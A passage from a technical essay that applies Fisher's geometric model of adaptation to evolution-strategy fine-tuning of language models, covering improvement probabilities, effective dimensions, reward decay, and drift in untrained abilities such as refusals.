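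Suppose the organism starts at distance z from the optimum and the mutation moves it a distance u toward the optimum. The rest of the movement is sideways. The new squared distance is z² − 2zu + r², which is less than z² only if u is greater than r²/(2z). In n dimensions, u averages zero with a standard deviation of r/√n, so the chance of improvement is about

1 − Φ(r√n/(2z))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation works well above about ten traits. The table uses exact values for one, two and three traits.

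| Traits (n) | Mutation a tenth of the way (r = z/10) | Mutation half the way (r = z/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 48% | 42% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| 25 | 40% | 11% |
| 100 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 6% | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

A short mutation helps whenever it moves toward the optimum if the organism has only one trait, but with many traits almost all of the mutation's length is at right angles to the direction of the optimum, and this sideways movement takes the organism farther away. The chance that a mutation helps never exceeds one half, and it shrinks as the organism approaches the optimum. Experiments on viruses that infect bacteria fit the predicted decline. In one that Tenaillon cites, up to 20% of mutations helped very unfit strains, while the experimenters detected no helpful mutations in the fittest ones.

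### Kimura's correction and Orr's cost of complexity

Fisher concluded that complex organisms adapt through very small steps. Motoo Kimura later pointed out that a helpful mutation also has to survive. It starts in a single individual, which may die for unrelated reasons, and its chance of spreading through the population is about twice its fitness advantage. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 98% of the time.

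In a simplified calculation, let x = r√n/(2z) be the scaled mutation size, and suppose that a helpful mutation's advantage is proportional to its size. Mutations of size x then contribute to adaptation in proportion to x[1 − Φ(x)]. At x = 0.1, 46% of mutations help, but each has little chance of spreading, so the contribution is only 0.046. At x = 2, only 2.3% help, and the contribution is about the same. The contribution peaks at 0.17 when x is about 0.75, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most. ES has no accidental deaths, but irregular scores have a similar effect because they hide the benefit of very small perturbations.

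Allen Orr found that complexity slows adaptation more than Fisher's formula suggests. With more traits, fewer mutations are helpful, and the helpful ones bring smaller gains, so they are also less likely to spread. The rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits. When helpful mutations are very rare, Tenaillon's formulas imply that each one that spreads closes an average of 4/n of the remaining gap in log-fitness, which is 4% for 100 traits and 0.4% for 1,000.

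How quickly the chance of improvement falls as traits are added also depends on whether a mutation's total length stays fixed. In *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, Hwang, Park and Krug (2016) instead fix the standard deviation σ of the change in each trait, a choice they say has more empirical support. The length is then σ√n, and the chance of improvement becomes 1 − Φ(σn/(2z)). Isotropic weight noise follows this rule because σ is the same for every weight, however many there are.

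### Relaxing the assumptions

Fisher's model assumes that selection acts equally on all traits, that each mutation affects all of them, and that there is one optimum. J. B. S. Haldane objected that this account of selection was too simple. *Fisher's Microscope and Haldane's Ellipse* (Waxman and Welch, 2005) showed that letting the strength of selection vary between traits is enough to answer his objection.

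The same change makes the model applicable to a neural network. If the loss has curvature λᵢ in direction i, isotropic noise raises it by an average of σ²Σλᵢ/2. The slope g makes individual results vary around that average by about σ‖g‖. When many directions contribute, the chance of improvement is therefore roughly

1 − Φ(σΣλᵢ/(2‖g‖))

Suppose k directions have equal curvature λ and the rest are flat. Then Σλᵢ = kλ and ‖g‖ = λz, where z is the distance to the optimum within those k directions. The formula reduces to 1 − Φ(σk/(2z)), which is Fisher's result with k in place of n.

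*Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (Blanquart, Achaz and colleagues, 2014) explains that rescaling the traits can make mutations equally large in every direction, so that only the strength of selection differs between directions. Many properties of the model then depend only on the sum of those strengths. This sum corresponds to the trace that determines how much damage weight noise does.

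One common way to count effective dimensions is P/(1 + CV²), where P is the number of directions and CV is the standard deviation of their curvatures divided by the mean. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* applies this count to neural networks evolved by mutation and selection. For a model with 1,000 equally steep directions and billions of flat ones, both this formula and the trace divided by the largest curvature give 1,000. The two counts can differ for other spectra, and no single count suits every question about noise.

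Biologists have also questioned whether each mutation affects every trait. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* reports that recent studies favor modular effects, in which a gene influences a group of related traits. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* applies this idea in a nested version of Fisher's model, where each mutation changes traits in only one module. Modularity reduces the cost of complexity but doesn't necessarily remove it. *The genetic architecture of repeated local adaptation to climate* cites studies of mice, nematodes and yeast suggesting that genes that affect more traits also have larger effects on each, which may also offset the cost.

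Complexity seems to hinder adaptation in real organisms less than early theory implied. Martin and Lenormand (2006), in *A GENERAL MULTIVARIATE EXTENSION OF FISHER'S GEOMETRICAL MODEL*, found only limited differences between bacteria, nematodes and fruit flies in how mutations affect fitness, and concluded that any hindrance was much weaker than earlier work suggested. Complexity may also be better measured for each gene than for the whole organism. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* found a closer match to Fisher's model this way.

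Even flexible versions of these models often fit biological data poorly. *Epistasis and the structure of fitness landscapes* (Blanquart and Bataillon, 2015) fitted such models to 26 datasets from nine biological systems. The models often reproduced the average effects of mutations and of their interactions, but they plausibly accounted for the full data in only three systems. A poor fit to neural networks would therefore not be unusual.

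### Applying the formula to four billion weights

Take a model with 4 billion weights, noise of σ = 0.001 per weight, and an optimum at a distance of 1. The noise vector has a length of about 63. A step longer than 2 can't end closer to an optimum that is 1 away, so the chance of improvement in Fisher's original model is zero. The table shows how this chance changes if only k directions matter, all equally, and the optimum is 1 away within those directions.

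| Directions that matter (k) | σk/(2z) | Chance of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 4 billion | 2 million | 0% |

The result is also sensitive to almost flat directions. Suppose 1,000 directions are steep and each of the others has one four-millionth as much curvature. Together, the almost flat directions double the trace, which lowers the chance from 31% to 16%.

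Gan and Isola found that, at the same noise scale, the share of perturbed Qwen2.5 models that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose with model size from 0% to 64%. This conflicts with the version of the simple model in which all directions matter equally. But it doesn't confirm that about 1,000 directions matter, because the measured share includes ties and lucky answers, which is how it can exceed the simple model's limit of 50%. The simple model's formula also assumes a smooth loss, while accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong.

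Nobody has measured z, either. The formula depends only on k/z, so 10,000 directions and an optimum at distance 10 would also give 31%. Varying the noise would be a better test. If k/z is 1,000, the chance should drop from 31% at σ = 0.001 to 16% at 0.002 and 7% at 0.003. Experimenters would need a smooth score, such as the likelihood of the correct answers, to see this drop clearly.

### Close to the optimum

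Fisher's model correctly predicts that helpful perturbations become rare as training succeeds. In the example with 1,000 directions, moving from a distance of 1 to 0.2 from the optimum reduces the chance of improvement to 0.6%. A population of 30 offspring would then include no improvements 83% of the time. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, saw the same trend in a digit-recognition network with about 10,000 weights, where about half of random directions improved the untrained network and none improved it at the optimum.

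Fisher's model predicts that adaptation nearly stops when mutants no longer outperform their parent. Dailey and colleagues found that evolution strategies (ES) keep improving the parent even then, because they average information from all the offspring about which direction to move. The model's error is therefore in how it represents selection, and counting fewer dimensions can't correct it.

Helpful perturbations can be nearly perpendicular to one another and still share a small useful component. Blanquart and colleagues show that in high dimensions even selected mutations point almost perpendicular to the direction of the optimum, because the useful component is tiny compared with the sideways movement. Averaging preserves that shared component while the rest partly cancels. Kucharavy and colleagues found that helpful perturbations were as close to perpendicular to one another as random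 ones and inferred that combining them was probably counterproductive, but the geometry doesn't support that inference.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues from the same near-perpendicularity that ordinary ES is ineffective and unstable in language models, and proposes searching a small space built from known descent directions instead. The sideways movement does accumulate as drift, but the tiny useful component was still enough for ES to learn Countdown.

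### Few directions, many ways to improve

In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that improvement depends on a small set of steep directions, which doesn't grow in proportion to the number of weights. They call this low-dimensional curvature. Larger models would then add mostly flat directions, which hinder random search very little.

If a task depends on only k coordinates of a perturbation, any two perturbations with the same k values improve the task equally, even if their other coordinates differ. Random search therefore only needs to draw suitable values for those few coordinates, and its chance of doing so doesn't depend on how many others there are, even if there are billions.

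Liang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on three question sets: GSM8K, ARC-C and WinoGrande. For each model, task and noise scale, they scored 240 perturbations and calculated the expected gain from choosing the best of N. At σ = 0.0003, the gain rose quickly and then flattened at an N of about 30 to 40. Larger models didn't need a larger N. Each task also had a range of small noise scales at which the best of 30 perturbations beat the original model at every model size.

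With normally distributed scores, the best of 30 lies about 2.0 standard deviations above the average and the best of 60 about 2.3, in any number of dimensions, so the flattening isn't evidence of low dimension. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such diminishing returns are generic. The best of 30 also beats the original, which is more informative. In Fisher's terms, the average damage is σk/(2z) standard deviations, and the best of 30 can overcome this damage only if it is below about 2 standard deviations. At σ = 0.0003, k/z must then be less than about 14,000. For a 7-billion-weight model with z = 1 and equal curvature everywhere, k/z would be 7 billion.

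This bound is rough because the same questions were used to choose the winner and to measure its gain. Liang and colleagues also didn't measure the full curvature spectrum, so they tested only a consequence of their hypothesis.

Gan and Isola connect their results to this account and to earlier work in which fine-tuning succeeded within a small random subspace. In one case, updating only 13 parameters was enough to learn mathematical reasoning. Such results show that a model can learn a task by changing its weights in a few directions, but changes in the other directions could still be harmful, so the results can't establish that the trace is small.

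Two perturbations that improve performance on a task equally can still differ in other ways, and Liang and colleagues mention safety as one possible difference. They suggest filtering a population of improved models by secondary goals, but they didn't test whether such models differ in how often they refuse requests.

### Rewards that rise and then decay

In Liang and colleagues' training runs, the reward often rose to a peak and then fell, even though the settings never changed. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K questions, using ES with populations of 10, 20 and 30. The population size affected when the reward peaked and how far it fell. GRPO produced a similar but noisier pattern. Ordinary overfitting can't explain the decline, because Liang and colleagues measured the reward on the training questions.

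In one toy model, the reward depends on 128 directions in weight space. Sixteen have a curvature of 1, and the other 112 have a curvature of 0.05. Each update moves the weights toward the optimum and adds random noise. The pull toward the optimum is 20 times stronger in the high-curvature directions, so the model improves quickly along them while noise slowly builds up along the others.

Each direction eventually costs about the same amount,

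ησ²/(4N)

where η is the step size and N is the population. Curvature cancels out of this formula because the weights wander farther in flatter directions. The 112 flatter directions therefore end up costing seven times as much as the 16 steep ones. The reward peaks when the steep directions have delivered most of their gains and the cost in the others is still building up. A clear peak also requires the model to start far from the optimum in the steep directions and close to it in the flatter ones.

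This mechanism complicates the idea that only a few directions matter. Directions with no curvature never reduce the reward, so the decline requires many directions with slight curvature. A few steep directions can control early progress while many flatter ones determine the final result. How much the reward declines depends on how long training continues.

Liang and colleagues suggest limiting the decline by stopping near the peak, using larger populations, or reducing the noise or step size. Lowering σ alone wouldn't slow the drift in versions of ES that standardize the scores. Liang and colleagues also allow for other causes of the decline, such as movement from one basin to another. GRPO's noise is uneven across directions and changes during training, so the toy model is a less secure explanation for GRPO.

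### Several goals at once

Fisher's model has one optimum, but a language model has many abilities with different losses. Moving the weights in one direction may barely change the loss on arithmetic but sharply change the loss on refusals. The number of effective dimensions therefore depends on the task, and an estimate from GSM8K doesn't measure how much noise would disrupt refusals.

Biologists have extended the model to several optima. *The fitness effect of mutations across environments* gives each environment its own optimum and relates a mutation's effect in one environment to its effect in another. In *Fisher's geometric model with a moving optimum*, Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014) let the optimum shift gradually as the environment changes. Fine-tuning on one task after another resembles both cases.

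*The geometry of evolutionary conflict* considers two optima that differ in only one trait. Conflict over that trait also keeps the other traits away from their best values, even though those values are the same at both optima. This happens because a mutation can spread if its benefit in the first trait outweighs small losses in the others. The average error in each trait stays about constant as the number of traits, n, grows, so the total distance from the optimum grows like √n.

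By analogy, alternating between a reward for helpfulness and one for refusal could disturb abilities that neither reward opposes. But the result assumes that all mutations are equally likely and describes selection of individual mutations. ES instead averages its perturbations, and a large enough population would reduce the sideways movement that causes the problem.

### A flat floor and an uneven edge

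The usual form of Fisher's model gives fitness a rounded peak. Tenaillon describes a version with an adjustable shape,

W = exp(−αDᵠ)

where W is fitness, D is the distance from the optimum, α sets how quickly fitness falls, and the exponent φ (usually written Q) sets the shape. The standard model has φ = 2. A larger exponent produces a flatter top and steeper sides.

| Distance from the optimum (α = 1) | Fitness, φ = 2 | Fitness, φ = 10 |
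|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 99.9% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 11% | almost 0% |

The second curve looks much like a safety basin, but no single exponent fits the measured losses. In the small GPT-2 model described earlier, doubling the noise from 0.005 to 0.01 multiplied the rise in loss by four, which implies an exponent of 2. Doubling the noise from 0.015 to 0.03 multiplied the rise in loss by about 13, which implies an exponent of 3.7.

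Changing the exponent also leaves the chance of improvement unchanged, because any step toward the optimum still raises fitness slightly. But in a real basin, most small steps don't change whether the model refuses. Some biological models include abrupt failure. For example, *Nonlinear Fitness Landscape of a Molecular Pathway* cites an extension of Fisher's model with a fitness cliff. A cliff at one fixed distance would still be wrong for language models, because their refusals fail at much shorter distances in harmful directions than in random ones.

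A single peak also can't represent the nested basins that Chen and colleagues describe, in which a language model can leave the safety basin and still write fluently. A better model of adaptation would need a separate boundary for each ability, with a distance that depends on the direction of the weight change. Springer and colleagues treat random movement over fixed curvature as a null model, which they say real fine-tuning systematically violates.

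### A trait that nothing selects

When ES trains a model on arithmetic alone, no selection acts directly on refusals. Similarly, a mutation that damages a fish's eyes doesn't reduce its chance of survival in a dark cave, so such mutations can accumulate until the population is blind. Selection may also favor smaller eyes because eyes take energy to maintain, so the lack of selection for sight may not be the whole explanation.

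Fisher's model includes a related effect in traits that selection does maintain. In a small population, some harmful mutations spread by chance, and biologists call the resulting loss of fitness the drift load. In Tenaillon's formula for the standard model, each trait lowers log-fitness by about 1/(4N), where N is the effective population size. With 100 traits and an effective population of 100, the total reduction is about 0.25, or a 22% loss of fitness. In Liang and colleagues' toy model, each direction likewise adds an equal loss that shrinks as the population grows.

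These losses level off because selection eventually balances the drift. Without selection, a trait's variance keeps growing with time. In the same way, the drift in a network's weights keeps growing along directions that don't affect the reward.

The analogy fails if arithmetic and refusals depend on the same directions in weight space, as Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest they often do. Selection for arithmetic could then protect refusals by correcting drift that damages both. In biology, selection can likewise preserve a gene for an unused trait if the gene has another function. But shared directions can also weaken refusals if the changes that improve arithmetic make the model more compliant.

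Many mutations disable a gene, so an unused trait tends to be lost as mutations accumulate. Small weight noise, by contrast, strengthens a refusal about as often as it weakens it, so drift in a network may look harmless at first and become more damaging as it builds up.

Developers can reverse the process in ways a population can't. They can restore a saved copy of the original weights, or anchor the model to it during training. They can also put refusals back under selection by adding harmful requests to the reward, as Latif and colleagues did.
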